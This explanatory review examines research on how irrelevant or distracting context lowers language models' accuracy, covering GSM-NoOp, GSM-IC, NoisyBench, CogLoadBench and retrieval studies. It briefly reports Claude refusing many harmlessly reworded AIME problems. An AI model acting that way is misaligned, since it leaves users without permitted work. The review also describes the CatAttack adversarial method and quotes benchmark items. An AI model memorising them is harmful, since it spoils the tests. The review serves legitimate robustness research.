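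With the bare prompt, these heads attend to the words of the prompt and to a marker at its start. Irrelevant text draws some of that attention away. Kukreja and colleagues therefore split each head's output into the part from the irrelevant text, $P_h$, and the part from everything else, $U_h$. $P_h$ raised the scores of words like "Computers", but on average it had almost no direct effect on the correct answer's score. That score fell because $U_h$ contributed less to it than before.

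A likely reason is that an attention head's weights always add up to one. Suppose a head puts all of its weight on "The capital of Germany is" and contributes 1.0 to the score for "Berlin". If 40% of that weight moved to the sentence about computers, the head's contribution to "Berlin" would fall to about 0.6, even though nothing in the sentence counts against "Berlin".

When Kukreja and colleagues replaced the irrelevant text with matched filler, the difference in support for the correct answer became much smaller. Part of the harm therefore seems to come from the extra text itself, whatever it's about.

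The model's support for the correct answer, "Berlin", weakens when words like "Computers" are copied to the last position, but the copying that Kukreja and colleagues tested doesn't explain the weaker support. They tested one way that copying could crowd out "Berlin" by restoring what the copying heads had contributed to where the intrusion heads attend. This barely changed the intrusion heads' attention and recovered little of the lost accuracy.

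### Blocking about ten heads

The split also suggests a remedy, which is to stop the intrusion heads from attending to the irrelevant text. The attention they would have spent on it then goes to the rest of the prompt, so a head's output changes from $P_h + U_h$ to

$$\frac{U_h}{1 - a_h}$$

provided that the head's inputs stay the same. In the invented example, $a_h$ is 0.4, and dividing 0.6 by 0.6 brings the contribution to "Berlin" back to 1.0. The head also stops promoting "Computers".

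Kukreja and colleagues used short factual prompts to choose about ten attention heads in each model, roughly 1% of the total, leaving out heads that the model also needs to find answers in helpful text. They then blocked the same heads in four other tests. Two of these add irrelevant details to arithmetic problems, HotpotQA adds unneeded Wikipedia paragraphs, and PubMedQA adds unrelated abstracts to questions about biomedical research. Averaged over the four tests, blocking the heads recovered 57% of the accuracy lost to the irrelevant material. A model whose accuracy had fallen from 80% to 60%, for instance, would return to about 71%.

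The recovery ranged from 63% on PubMedQA to 49% on HotpotQA. HotpotQA paragraphs often name people and places of the type the question asks for, so some of the added text is closer to a meaningful distractor than to noise. The same heads apparently contribute to the harm from both distractors and noise. Four tests are too few to show whether competing candidate answers explain the lower recovery on HotpotQA.

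Blocking more heads made the results worse. Recovery fell to 31% with twenty heads, some of which the model also uses for helpful text. In an earlier experiment, Kukreja and colleagues replaced the output of all the attention heads in the middle third of the model with what those heads produce when there is no irrelevant text. This restored between 41% and 90% of the correct answer's lost score in four of the five models, but it also removed much of the benefit of text that contained the answer (68% in Llama).

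Another test replaced everything the model had computed at the last position in one layer with the result from a clean prompt. This recovered 98% of the lost accuracy, which shows that nearly all of the damage passes through that position. The replacement isn't a practical defence, because anyone who has the clean prompt can use that prompt instead.

Even blocking ten heads requires someone to mark which part of the prompt is context, and the method doesn't determine whether that context is relevant. It also requires access to the model's internals, which users of most commercial models don't have.

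The main tests used four open models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, none of which had been further trained to act as an assistant. All four are now old and much smaller than the strongest current models. The heads were identified using short prompts with one-word answers, where the model cannot reason before it responds. A model that first writes out which parts of its context are relevant might still have heads like these, but their effect on its final answer could be quite different.

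## Can one irrelevant detail spoil a mathematics problem?

One irrelevant detail was often enough to make language models up to 2024 answer a simple word problem incorrectly. These models could do the arithmetic, but they tended to use every number in the problem, even irrelevant ones. This tendency usually helps, because school problems rarely include numbers that pupils don't need. Someone writing an adversarial question can exploit it by adding an irrelevant number.

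### Oliver's kiwis

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) includes this problem: Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks double Friday's number, but five of those are a bit smaller than average. How many kiwis does he have?

A small kiwi is still a kiwi, so the five don't matter:

$$44 + 58 + 2 \times 44 = 190$$

OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis from Sunday's 88 and answered 185. The rest of their working was correct.

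The remark about size is a meaningful distractor, because its writer could have predicted the wrong answer, 185. When a reading passage contains a distractor, the wrong answer is usually a name or phrase in the text, but 185 appears nowhere in Oliver's problem. The model produces it by carrying out an extra operation that the distractor suggests.

Mirzadeh and colleagues think models learned to subtract here because similar remarks in their training problems did call for subtraction, as a remark that five of the kiwis were rotten would. They also found that models often multiplied when a problem contained the word "discount", whatever the context.

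### What makes an irrelevant sentence distracting

A year earlier, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) varied the irrelevant detail systematically in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*. They took 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of over 8,000 school word problems, and added one sentence to each, just before the question. In one problem, Jeanne needs tickets for three fairground rides. The added sentence might say that Jeanne's neighbour rides 8 kilometres to the bus station every day, or give the shoe size of somebody called Jack.

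They built these sentences from templates with three choices:

- The sentence could be on the problem's topic or off it.
- The person in it could have a name connected with the problem, such as "Jeanne's neighbour", or an unconnected one.
- The number could be similar in size to one in the problem or its solution (within a factor of ten), or very different.

The combinations gave 58,052 problems, which they called GSM-IC. They checked by hand that the sentences were acceptable English and left the answer unchanged, then tested models on a sample of 4,000. The table gives the accuracy of code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that is now long out of date, with three ways of prompting it:

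| Added sentence | Reason step by step | Split into smaller problems first | Write a Python program |
|---|---|---|---|
| On topic | 63.1% | 70.8% | 44.1% |
| Off topic | 80.7% | 83.4% | 63.5% |
| Connected name | 68.3% | 77.0% | 50.7% |
| Unconnected name | 76.6% | 78.2% | 58.4% |
| Similar number | 70.2% | 77.2% | 54.3% |
| Very different number | 74.6% | 77.8% | 54.5% |

The topic mattered most, making a difference of 13 to 19 points, compared with 1 to 8 points for names and less than 5 for the size of the number. A second model, text-davinci-003, also did worse with on-topic sentences, but names made almost no difference to its accuracy when it reasoned step by step. So the prior is probably a bit narrower than "use every number". These models were more likely to go wrong when the sentence seemed to belong to the problem, even if its number was implausibly large or small.

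Some of the errors did not come from the irrelevant number. In one problem, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap that lasts two months, so she spends $48 on soap in a year. The added detail is that her neighbour buys shampoo and moisturiser every 10 months. When the model split the problem into smaller ones, it used the 10 months and answered $960. When it reasoned step by step, it ignored the 10 but also failed to account for a bar lasting two months, and answered $96. Its Python program gave $192. The writer of the added sentence might have predicted an answer based on the 10 months, but probably not the other two wrong answers, so the same sentence can act as both a meaningful distractor and noise.

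Step-by-step accuracy was 95% on the original 100 problems and 72.4% with the added sentences. The drop probably overstates the harm somewhat, because Shi and colleagues chose problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve. Step-by-step prompting scored only about 60% on ordinary GSM8K problems, so some of its successes on the chosen 100 may have been lucky, and even a harmless rewording could have turned them into failures. The comparison between on-topic and off-topic sentences is more reliable, since both were tested on the same problems.

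Shi and colleagues also counted how many of the 100 problems a model solved in every version they tested. With step-by-step prompting, the count was only 6. This is a strict measure, because the sample contained about 40 versions of each problem. A model with an independent 5% chance of error on each version would get all 40 right only about 13% of the time.

### How far scores fell on GSM-NoOp

Oliver's problem comes from GSM-NoOp, which Mirzadeh and colleagues made by taking their own variants of GSM8K problems and adding statements that seem relevant but don't affect the answer. A "no-op" is a programming instruction that does nothing. To make the variants, they turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with slots for names and numbers, then generated 50 versions of each. The models saw eight worked examples before each problem and reasoned step by step.

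| Model | Without the detail | With the detail | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% | 62.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88.3% | 30.0% | 58.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.6% | 18.6% | 56.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.7% | 54.1% | 37.6 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% | 31.8 |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% | 28.5 |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% | 15.3 |

The paper's headline figure is a drop of up to 65%. This refers to Phi-3-mini, a small model, which fell by that many percentage points from its score of 83.7% on the original GSM8K test. The best model in the study, o1-preview, lost about a quarter as many points, though its error rate still tripled. Very weak models lost few points only because their original scores were so low. Gemma 2B, for example, fell from 8.2% to 4.7%.

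Other researchers have disputed whether some of the smaller differences in the paper are statistically significant, such as those between GSM8K and the variants without a distracting detail. The drops in accuracy on GSM-NoOp are much larger than the disputed differences.

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data, without genuine logical reasoning. To test whether better examples would help, they replaced the eight worked examples in the prompt with eight solved versions of the same problem, which had different numbers and left out the irrelevant detail. A model that copied the steps would have got the right answer. Yet the scores of models such as Llama 3 8B hardly changed, although some models that were weaker on ordinary problems did much better. The models that didn't improve evidently kept using the extra number despite eight demonstrations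 of how to solve the problem without it. This is hard to explain as pattern-matching to the prompt, but it fits a strong habit from training.

### Would a careful reader ignore the detail?

One objection to GSM-NoOp is that a reader may reasonably take the added detail as relevant, because people don't normally mention things for no reason. If so, the problem may no longer have a single correct answer.

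This objection mostly fails for Oliver's problem, because no sensible reading of "how many kiwis does Oliver have" leaves out the small ones. The word "but" does suggest that the small kiwis are an exception, and a pupil who expects to need every number might subtract them.

Two other published examples are more doubtful. In one, Liam buys 24 erasers that now cost $6.75 each, 10 notebooks at $11 and a ream of paper at $19. The question asks what he should pay now, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". The correct answer is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90. This is a mistake, because the problem clearly says the prices are current. However, "assuming" normally introduces something the reader should use.

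The other example asks how much more 10 loaves of sourdough at $9 cost than 10 muffins at $3, "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The accepted answer is $60, since giving bread away doesn't change what it cost. Both o1-preview and o1-mini subtracted the donated items first and answered $39. A person might do the same, because an "if" clause in a question usually affects the answer. Putting the donation in a separate sentence before the question would make the problem fairer.

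Outsiders can't count how many problems in GSM-NoOp have this flaw because the set hasn't been released, according to *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (Qu and Gomes, 2026).

Giving the same problems to people would help settle the matter, but neither Shi and colleagues nor Mirzadeh and colleagues report doing so. Shi and colleagues do cite psychology studies from 1979 to 2002 in which irrelevant information made some children and even some adults worse at solving problems. Those studies don't show how many people would answer 185.

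### Where the extra step enters

Qu and Gomes wrote their own version of GSM-NoOp and used it to find out where inside a model the mistake happens. They mainly studied Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from 2024 with 80 layers. According to their account, the model solves a word problem in four stages:

1. It drops the details of the story, such as names. Oliver's problem becomes one about a quantity picked on each of three days.
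2. It plans the operations. If $a$ is Friday's number and $b$ is Saturday's, the right plan is $a + b + 2a$.
3. It fills in the numbers, giving $44 + 58 + 2 \times 44$.
4. It calculates the answer.

To locate the second stage, they used pairs of problems that were alike except that one needed an extra operation. They gave the model the longer problem with a worked solution to the shorter one, which left out the extra step. They then replaced the model's internal state at the end of that solution with its state from the shorter problem. If that state already contained the plan, the model should treat the solution as complete and give its answer instead of working out the missing step. On a scale where 1 is the full effect, the replacement scored 0.08 at layer 30 and 0.88 at layer 36, so the plan seems to be in place by about layer 36.

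When they applied similar methods to problems with an irrelevant detail, they traced the failure to this planning stage. In Oliver's case, the faulty plan would be $a + b + (2a - c)$, where $c$ is the number of small kiwis. This fits the published answers, in which the models follow that plan without arithmetic errors and get 185.

Qu and Gomes also found a small set of attention heads that attended to the irrelevant clause. Some pushed the model toward the wrong plan, and others pushed it away. Strengthening the second group corrected about half of the failures. Switching off either group made the model fail badly on problems it could normally solve, so removing them is not a workable fix.

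This weakens the claim that models fail on GSM-NoOp because they don't reason at all. Llama-3.3-70B seems to follow an orderly procedure and make a mistake in one part of it. The procedure may still depend on habits from training, since something must lead the model to treat "five of them were smaller" as a reason to subtract.

### More facts and more steps

GSM-IC and GSM-NoOp add a single detail to each problem. In GSM-DC, Yang and colleagues varied the number of irrelevant facts from 1 to 15 and the number of reasoning steps from 2 to 5. For each problem, a program draws a graph in which each point is a quantity and each line shows that one quantity depends on another. It marks the path that leads to the answer, attaches quantities that the answer doesn't need, and turns everything into sentences in shuffled order.

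In one problem, slightly simplified, the Arts Campus has 3 T&T supermarkets, the Science Park has one more Zion Market than that, and the Arts Campus has four times as many meat markets as the Science Park has Zion Markets. The solver must find the number of meat markets. One of the irrelevant facts defines the number of seafood supermarkets as the sum of three other quantities, including the number of meat markets. This is a harder distractor than a neighbour's bicycle ride because it is tied to the quantities that matter. The solver has to notice that the seafood count depends on the answer, not the other way round.

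Yang and colleagues tested six models, including Grok-3-Beta and GPT-4.1, both from 2025. On five-step problems, the share of solutions with every step correct fell as follows:

| Model | 1 irrelevant fact | 15 irrelevant facts |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-Beta | 43% | 19% |
| GPT-4.1 | 26% | 2% |

A solution counted as correct in these figures only if every equation was correct and used only quantities that the model had already defined, so the 2% for GPT-4.1 is not the share of final answers it got right. Final answers also got worse with more irrelevant facts, but their accuracy stayed relatively high. The arithmetic is unusual too. All numbers wrap around at 5, so the published solution records the 16 meat markets from the three steps above as 1. This may partly explain why the scores were low even with one irrelevant fact.

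The decline was steeper on longer problems. Yang and colleagues summarise it with the formula

$$E \propto m^{\delta}$$

where $E$ is the error rate, $m$ is the number of irrelevant facts and $\delta$ describes how sensitive the model is to them. For Grok-3-Beta, they estimate $\delta$ at 0.11 for two-step problems and 0.49 for five-step ones. The second estimate doesn't fit the table. With $\delta = 0.49$, going from 1 fact to 15 would multiply the error rate by about 3.8, but Grok-3-Beta's error rate started at 57% and rose to 81%, which is only 1.4 times as high. The formula is therefore a poor guide to the size of the effect.

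### Do cats confuse reasoning models?

The details in these three sets were written for particular problems, or at least for one kind of problem. Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, looked for sentences that would lead a model to a wrong answer when appended to any mathematics problem. In their method, CatAttack, one model proposes additions to a problem, a second answers it, and a third judges whether the answer is wrong. They ran it on DeepSeek V3, which is cheaper to query than a reasoning model, and found additions that produced wrong answers for 574 of 1,618 problems. About 114 of the altered problems also produced wrong answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from the same company.

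People then checked the problems that had fooled R1 and judged that only 60% still meant the same as the original. An automatic count of successes would have included many problems whose meaning had changed.

From the valid cases, Rajeev and colleagues picked three general sentences and added them to 225 new problems. This table shows how many times more often the models erred than they did without an added sentence, assuming that the paper numbers the sentences the same way throughout:

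| Added sentence | DeepSeek R1 | Smaller model trained on R1's output |
|---|---|---|
| Always save at least 20% of your earnings | 1.7 | 1.94 |
| Cats sleep for most of their lives | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| Could the answer be around 175? | 2.0 | 1.24 |
| At least one of the three succeeded | 3.0 | 2.83 |

On this reading, the sentence about cats had no effect on R1, although according to the paper's abstract it more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. These figures are from the paper's first version (March 2025), which its authors revised in July.

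The threefold increase in the last row is also weaker evidence than it looks. R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5% with the three sentences combined, but the combined figure gives the model three chances to fail on each problem. If each attempt had an independent 1.5% chance of error, at least one of the three would go wrong about 4.4% of the time even if the sentences had no effect. Errors tend to recur on the same hard problems, so chance alone would probably produce somewhat less than that. The single-sentence figures are fairer, but they are based on very few errors, since 1.5% of 225 problems is between three and four.

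The individual examples are more informative because they show different kinds of mistake. In one, Kim spends $25,000 to open a store, has expenses of $1,500 a month and takes 10 months to earn back the cost. Her monthly revenue must be $2,500 + $1,500 = $4,000. After the advice about saving 20%, DeepSeek V3 answered $4,625. That is the result if the $2,500 is only the 80% left after saving:

$$\frac{2500}{0.8} + 1500 = 4625$$

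The model seems to have used the spare number, as in Oliver's problem. The sentence about cats contains no number, so it counts as noise. The question about 175 suggests a wrong answer. In a geometry problem whose answer is 61, R1 reached no solution it accepted and answered 175, stating that the problem suggested it. A person might also treat such a question as a hint, so it tests something closer to deference than to distraction.

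The added sentences sometimes made responses longer. R1's response was more than 1.5 times its original length in 28% of cases, and o1's in 26.4%. For o1 and o3-mini, Rajeev and colleagues report response length but not error rate. Length also varies between attempts at the same problem, so the added sentences may not have caused all of these increases.

### What about models from 2026?

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of GSM-IC, GSM-NoOp, GSM-DC or CatAttack on models from 2026. The accuracy drops reported in 2023 and 2024 therefore can't show how often a current model would subtract the small kiwis. Testing one on the problem about Oliver wouldn't settle the question either, because the model may have seen that problem in training.

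Research from 2026 often uses older models. Qu and Gomes studied a model from 2024, and *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) tested the Llama 2 family, from 2023, on word problems with irrelevant numbers added.

The closest results for newer models come from different tests. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 changes to the text of problems from AIME, an American competition for strong school students. The changes altered how the text was presented but added no irrelevant facts that a model could use in its calculation. The leading commercial models mostly handled the changes well, except Claude, which refused many of the altered problems. The accuracy of open models fell by up to 54% on average.

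*The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) added irrelevant context and found that the average scores of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 changed by about two points at most. The largest fall, 2.1 points, was for GPT-5.4 with its reasoning switched off. However, a stable average can hide changes in individual answers. If irrelevant context spoils five correct answers and fixes five wrong ones, the score stays the same.

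## Do meaningful distractors do more harm than noise?

Meaningful distractors usually do more harm than the same amount of noise, but a large amount of noise can do more harm than a few distractors. Scrambling the order of a problem's sentences can do as much harm as either. Several later experiments tried both distractors and noise on the same questions, which allowed a comparison that the contest questions didn't.

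### The same questions in four settings

The broadest comparison is NoisyBench, the benchmark in *Lost in the Noise*. It takes 2,766 questions from eleven existing datasets and presents each one in four settings: with no added text, with random documents, with random chat history from other people's conversations, and with a hard negative. The added text normally comes before the question. These are the scores of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did best of the seven models on the clean questions:

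| Dataset | What it tests | Clean | Random documents | Random chat | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SealQA | Questions with search results | 65.6 | 65.1 | 64.8 | 64.0 |
| MultihopRAG | Facts from several documents | 84.0 | 81.0 | 82.8 | 33.0 |
| MuSiQue | Facts from several documents | 87.3 | 85.0 | 84.9 | 37.4 |
| BBEH-Mini | Logical reasoning | 70.2 | 66.3 | 58.5 | 35.2 |
| AIME25 | Competition mathematics | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
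| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 84.4 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 69.8 |
| Self-awareness | Unwanted tendencies | 97.9 | 85.4 | 76.3 | 92.1 |
| Survival instinct | Unwanted tendencies | 84.4 | 79.3 | 53.7 | 82.5 |
| BBQ | Social bias | 94.0 | 90.0 | 84.0 | 60.5 |
| TauBench retail | Customer service with tools | 74.8 | 70.4 | 40.0 | 25.2 |
| TauBench airline | Customer service with tools | 52.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 44.0 |

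On MultihopRAG, random documents lowered the model's score by 3 points and hard negatives lowered it by 51. That gap is more striking because most of these datasets score the estimated chance that at least one of several attempts is correct, with eight attempts where the original dataset doesn't set a number. If a distractor misled a model half the time, the model would still get at least one of eight independent attempts right 99.6% of the time. To lower the score this much, a distractor has to mislead the model nearly every time. The two TauBench sets instead require every attempt to succeed, so even occasional errors lower their scores a lot.

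The paper's headline figure, a fall of up to 80%, is misleading for a different reason. It compares harmonic means, which for $n$ scores $x_i$ are

$$H = \frac{n}{\sum_i 1/x_i}$$

A single score near zero makes one of the terms $1/x_i$ very large, which greatly lowers the harmonic mean. The 80% drop comes from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model whose TauBench retail score fell from 10.2 to 0.8 with hard negatives. Its harmonic mean fell from 32.4 to 6.3, but its ordinary average fell only about 45%, from 48.5 to 26.8.

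Hard negatives still produce the lowest scores when results are compared by ordinary averages. Over all seven models and eleven datasets, the average is 68.5 with no added text, 58.7 with random documents, 56.8 with random chat and 48.0 with hard negatives. Hard negatives therefore lower the average by about twice as much as random documents do. They gave the lowest average for every model, including the two most resistant to them.

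Length could explain part of this, since the main test doesn't keep the hard negatives and the random text the same length. So in another experiment, *Lost in the Noise* mixed the kinds of text while holding the total length constant. Mixtures with hard negatives did more harm than mixtures without them.

### Where random text did more harm

The averages hide many exceptions. With seven models and eleven datasets, there are 77 pairs of scores to compare. Hard negatives gave a lower score than random documents in 53 of them, a higher score in 21 and the same score in 3. Two of the models even show opposite patterns on the same two datasets:

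| Model | Dataset | Clean | Random documents | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MultihopRAG | 84.0 | 81.0 | 33.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | MultihopRAG | 70.0 | 41.0 | 63.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | AIME25 | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | AIME25 | 76.0 | 69.8 | 41.4 |

Gemini's result on AIME25 is a weak exception, because its scores with the two kinds of added text differ by less than one problem. The 2025 competition had two exams of 15 problems each, so one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points.

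DeepSeek-R1's result on MultihopRAG is harder to explain. Its score fell 29 points with random documents, while no other model lost more than 10. With hard negatives, it lost only 6.7 points and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b lost only 4.6, while the other five models lost between 37 and 51. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b were also the only models that the researchers ran through an outside service called Together AI. The difference may come from the models or from how the service handled long prompts.

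Random chat did the most harm of the three additions on both the self-awareness and survival-instinct tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, but not for the other four models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's survival-instinct score fell 31 points with random chat and only 2 with hard negatives. In these tests, models choose between answers that reveal an unwanted tendency and answers that don't, so earlier conversation might change how a model presents itself without making any fact harder to find. Random chat was also the longest kind of added text.

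One of the paper's claims about random text doesn't match its results. It reports that random distractors lowered scores on BBQ, the test of social bias, from 94.0 to 60.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 93.0 to 33.7 for DeepSeek-R1. But 60.5 and 33.7 are the scores with hard negatives. With random documents, the two models scored 90.0 and 87.0.

### Were the hard negatives really distractors?

The hard negatives came from two sources, which may explain some of the exceptions. For SealQA, MultihopRAG and MuSiQue, NoisyBench uses misleading documents from the original datasets. When questions are about linked facts, such a document is likely to contain a competing answer, such as another company or date.

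Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the hard negatives for the other datasets. The ones for AIME25 and GPQA-Diamond discuss concepts from the question but, by design, have nothing to do with its answer. For example, an essay on modular arithmetic placed before a problem about remainders doesn't suggest a wrong answer, so by the definitions used here it is closer to on-topic noise than to a meaningful distractor. This fits the results of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which lost the most on the two datasets with ready-made documents about linked facts and little on AIME25, but not those of DeepSeek-R1, which lost 35 points on AIME25.

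A language model filtered the hard negatives in two steps. The first step discarded any that might change the question or its answer, and the second discarded any that contained or implied the correct answer. Together they removed 2.7% of the samples. In the first step, the model had to judge whether the distractor, described in the instructions as an "incorrect option", was the same type of thing as the correct answer (for example, whether both were dates). This test suits multiple-choice options but not long documents. The filter may therefore have missed some documents that did change the answer, and the paper doesn't describe any human check.

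### A fixed problem presented in different ways

Hard negatives differ from random documents in several ways at once, including topic, style and length. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (Gupta, Liu and Zou, 2026) introduces a more controlled test, CogLoadBench, which keeps a problem fixed and changes one aspect of its presentation at a time. The name comes from cognitive load theory in psychology, which separates the difficulty of a task from the difficulty that poor presentation adds.

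CogLoadBench has three kinds of problem:

- In a chain problem, one invented substance turns into another over five steps, and the question asks where a given substance came from.
- In a maths problem, somebody gains and loses objects, and the question asks how many are left.
- In an analogy, pairs of words carry short codes that follow a hidden rule. Nevada has the code "ho" and Las Vegas has "!ho", so if New York has "go", Buffalo should have "!go".

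Each prompt normally contains several complete problems of the same kind, usually ten for maths and chains and five for analogies. It then repeats one question and tells the model to answer only that. The other problems act as distractors, and Gupta and colleagues could make them similar to the target or unrelated to it. They tested five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on 200 problems for each comparison. The next table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points:

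| Change in presentation | Maths | Chains | Analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar distractors in place of unrelated ones | −8.1 | +4.0 | −31.3 |
| Lines shuffled within each problem | −13.2 | −2.5 | −20.7 |
| Lines of all the problems mixed together | −34.4 | −14.2 | −31.2 |
| Part of the problem left implicit | −7.9 | −36.9 | −11.3 |
| A word-counting task added | −6.1 | −2.4 | −4.2 |

Similar distractors did the most harm in the analogies, where accuracy fell from 52.3% to 21.0%. But this result is open to serious doubt, because people may no longer be able to find the correct answer. An unrelated distractor might use animals and a different rule, so a model can tell that a new pair of places should follow the rule for places. A similar distractor also uses places, but with a different rule. According to the paper's description, the prompt would then contain three pairs of places that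 follow the right rule and twelve that don't, with no obvious sign of which to copy.

The scores are consistent with that worry. The prompt lists three possible rules, so guessing among them would give about 33%, but two of the models scored 13% and 12% with similar distractors. These models were probably copying a rule from the distractors.

The maths result is smaller but more convincing. In one published example, Julia starts with 195 scones, gives some away and gets some back. The similar distractor is also about Julia, but she has cookies. The question asks about scones, so it has a single answer, and a model goes wrong only if it mixes up the two stories. Average accuracy fell from 87.8% to 79.7%. The largest of the Qwen3 models, with 14 billion parameters, lost 1.5 points, while Llama 3.1 8B lost 15.5.

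In the chain problems, similar distractors raised accuracy from 93.8% to 97.8%. Every substance has its own invented name, such as Wesalu or Sexefe, so the name in the question identifies the right chain. Similarly, the sentence about Paris that raised the score for "Berlin" named the country it was about. A similar text evidently does much less harm when the question contains something that only the right text matches.

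### Can complexity alone do as much harm?

Shuffling tests the effect of complexity, because it adds no words and points to no wrong answer. When Gupta and colleagues mixed the lines of ten maths problems, accuracy fell from 89.5% to 55.1%, more than four times the loss from similar distractors. Each line kept a label showing its problem and its position in that problem, so the original order could be recovered.

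This doesn't quite show that complexity can do as much harm without competing candidates. The other nine problems were in the prompt all along, and mixing their lines with the target's made it much easier to pick up a wrong number. Some of the 34 points therefore probably come from models using numbers from the other problems.

Shuffling the lines within each problem is a better test, because the other problems are still there but stay separate. Accuracy fell 13 points to 76.3%. In the scones problem, every step adds or subtracts, so the order doesn't affect the total, but the models still did worse when it changed. Complexity thus lowered accuracy more here than replacing unrelated distractors with similar ones did. Gupta and colleagues did not test a shuffled problem on its own, so the loss might have been smaller without the nine other problems.

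Leaving part of a problem implicit also greatly reduced accuracy on the chains, from 91.3% to 54.4%. The change looks trivial to a reader. "Rodipu is converted into Tisape" becomes "The latter is converted into Tisape", right after a sentence that ends with Rodipu. The maths version is less fair because it replaces a name with "the first person mentioned", which in a prompt with ten problems could mean somebody in the first one.

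Gupta and colleagues also looked for signs of these effects inside the models. For each model, they trained a small classifier to recognise the harder version of a prompt from the model's internal activity before it answers. They trained it on four kinds of change and tested it on the fifth. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.989 on the number of distractors and 0.754 on shuffling, but only 0.579 on the similarity of distractors. The classifier should have scored higher on similarity if similar distractors made a prompt harder to process in the same way as shuffling or extra text. Four matched pairs of examples raised its score on similarity to 0.755, so similar distractors do affect the model's internal activity, but differently from the other changes.

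Steering two models away from the activity associated with harder prompts raised the F1 score of their answers on real documents by an average of only 0.42 points.

### Four similar extracts or nineteen random ones

The same study includes a test on real documents with OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025. In one part, a model had to find the clause that answered a question about a commercial contract. The prompt contained the right extract and a varying number of extracts from other contracts, which were either random or the closest matches to the right one. These are the F1 scores:

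| Other extracts | GPT-5, random | GPT-5, similar | Sonnet 4.5, random | Sonnet 4.5, similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5 | 68.5 | 78.0 | 78.0 |
| 4 | 61.1 | 50.1 | 73.5 | 64.4 |
| 19 | 49.5 | 35.3 | 60.2 | 50.6 |
| 49 | 40.8 | 29.1 | 53.6 | 40.5 |

The similar extracts always did more harm than the same number of random ones. But four similar extracts lowered GPT-5's score about as much as nineteen random ones, and forty-nine random ones clearly lowered it more. As more extracts were added, the gap between random and similar ones stayed at about 9 to 14 points for these two models, while the loss from random extracts kept growing. The content of extra documents therefore matters most when there are only a few, but the amount of text matters at least as much when there are dozens.

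The random extracts also came from contracts, and some may have contained a clause of the kind the question asked for, so they were not pure noise. Unrelated text might have done less harm.

In the other part of the test, the questions were about scientific papers, and the distractors were whole papers. Six unrelated papers lowered GPT-5's score from 50.6 to 37.9, and six similar ones lowered it to 33.7. Most of the drop therefore occurred even when the added papers were unrelated. Even a paper on the same topic is mostly noise, because most of its passages are irrelevant to any given question.

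### Random documents that seemed to help

*The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2024) reported that distracting documents lowered a model's accuracy, while documents picked at random could raise it by up to 35%. The study looked at retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system finds documents and places them in the prompt. Distracting documents are ones the search system ranks highly although they don't contain the answer. If someone asks what colour Napoleon's horse was, for example, a passage about the colour of Joséphine's horse is distracting.

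Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, repeated the experiment and got nearly the same results with the original settings. This table shows the accuracy of Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023, on questions that people had typed into Google. The prompt always included the document with the answer, either right before the question ("near") or before all the added documents ("far"):

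| Added documents | Distracting, near | Random, near | Distracting, far | Random, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.5% | 56.5% | 56.5% | 56.5% |
| 1 | 42.8% | 48.8% | 45.9% | 46.9% |
| 4 | 37.8% | 52.0% | 27.5% | 30.8% |
| 10 | 37.1% | 55.9% | 25.7% | 33.9% |
| 14 | 41.4% | 58.7% | 25.9% | 35.5% |

Distracting documents did more harm than random ones in every row, but the answer's position also mattered. Ten random documents were almost harmless when the answer was next to the question, but when they came between the two, accuracy fell to 33.9%. That is lower than with ten distracting documents and the answer next to the question.

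The small gain from 14 random documents turned out to be a side effect of the prompt. The model was told to answer in at most five tokens, or to write "NO-RES" if it found no answer, and its responses were cut off after 15 tokens. With the same prompt, the newer Llama 3 8B scored 14.6% when it had only the correct document and 68.7% when twelve random documents were added. Mazuryk and colleagues found that its responses were mostly a blank line followed by a note such as "extract max 5 tokens". The random documents raised the score mostly by stopping the model from writing these notes, rather than by helping it find the answer.

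They then gave the models a clearer instruction in the chat format they were trained on, and allowed 100 tokens. Llama 3 now scored 87.0% with the right document alone and 85.1% with 14 random ones added. The four other models lost between 0.2 and 2.6 points. Random documents neither helped nor did much harm, at least when the right document was next to the question.

Mazuryk and colleagues did not rerun the distracting-document test with the better prompt. The settings may also explain some of the gap between the two kinds of document in the table. For instance, a model that has to answer in five tokens or write "NO-RES" can't explain that one passage is about Joséphine's horse and another about Napoleon's.

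### How distracting is a single passage?

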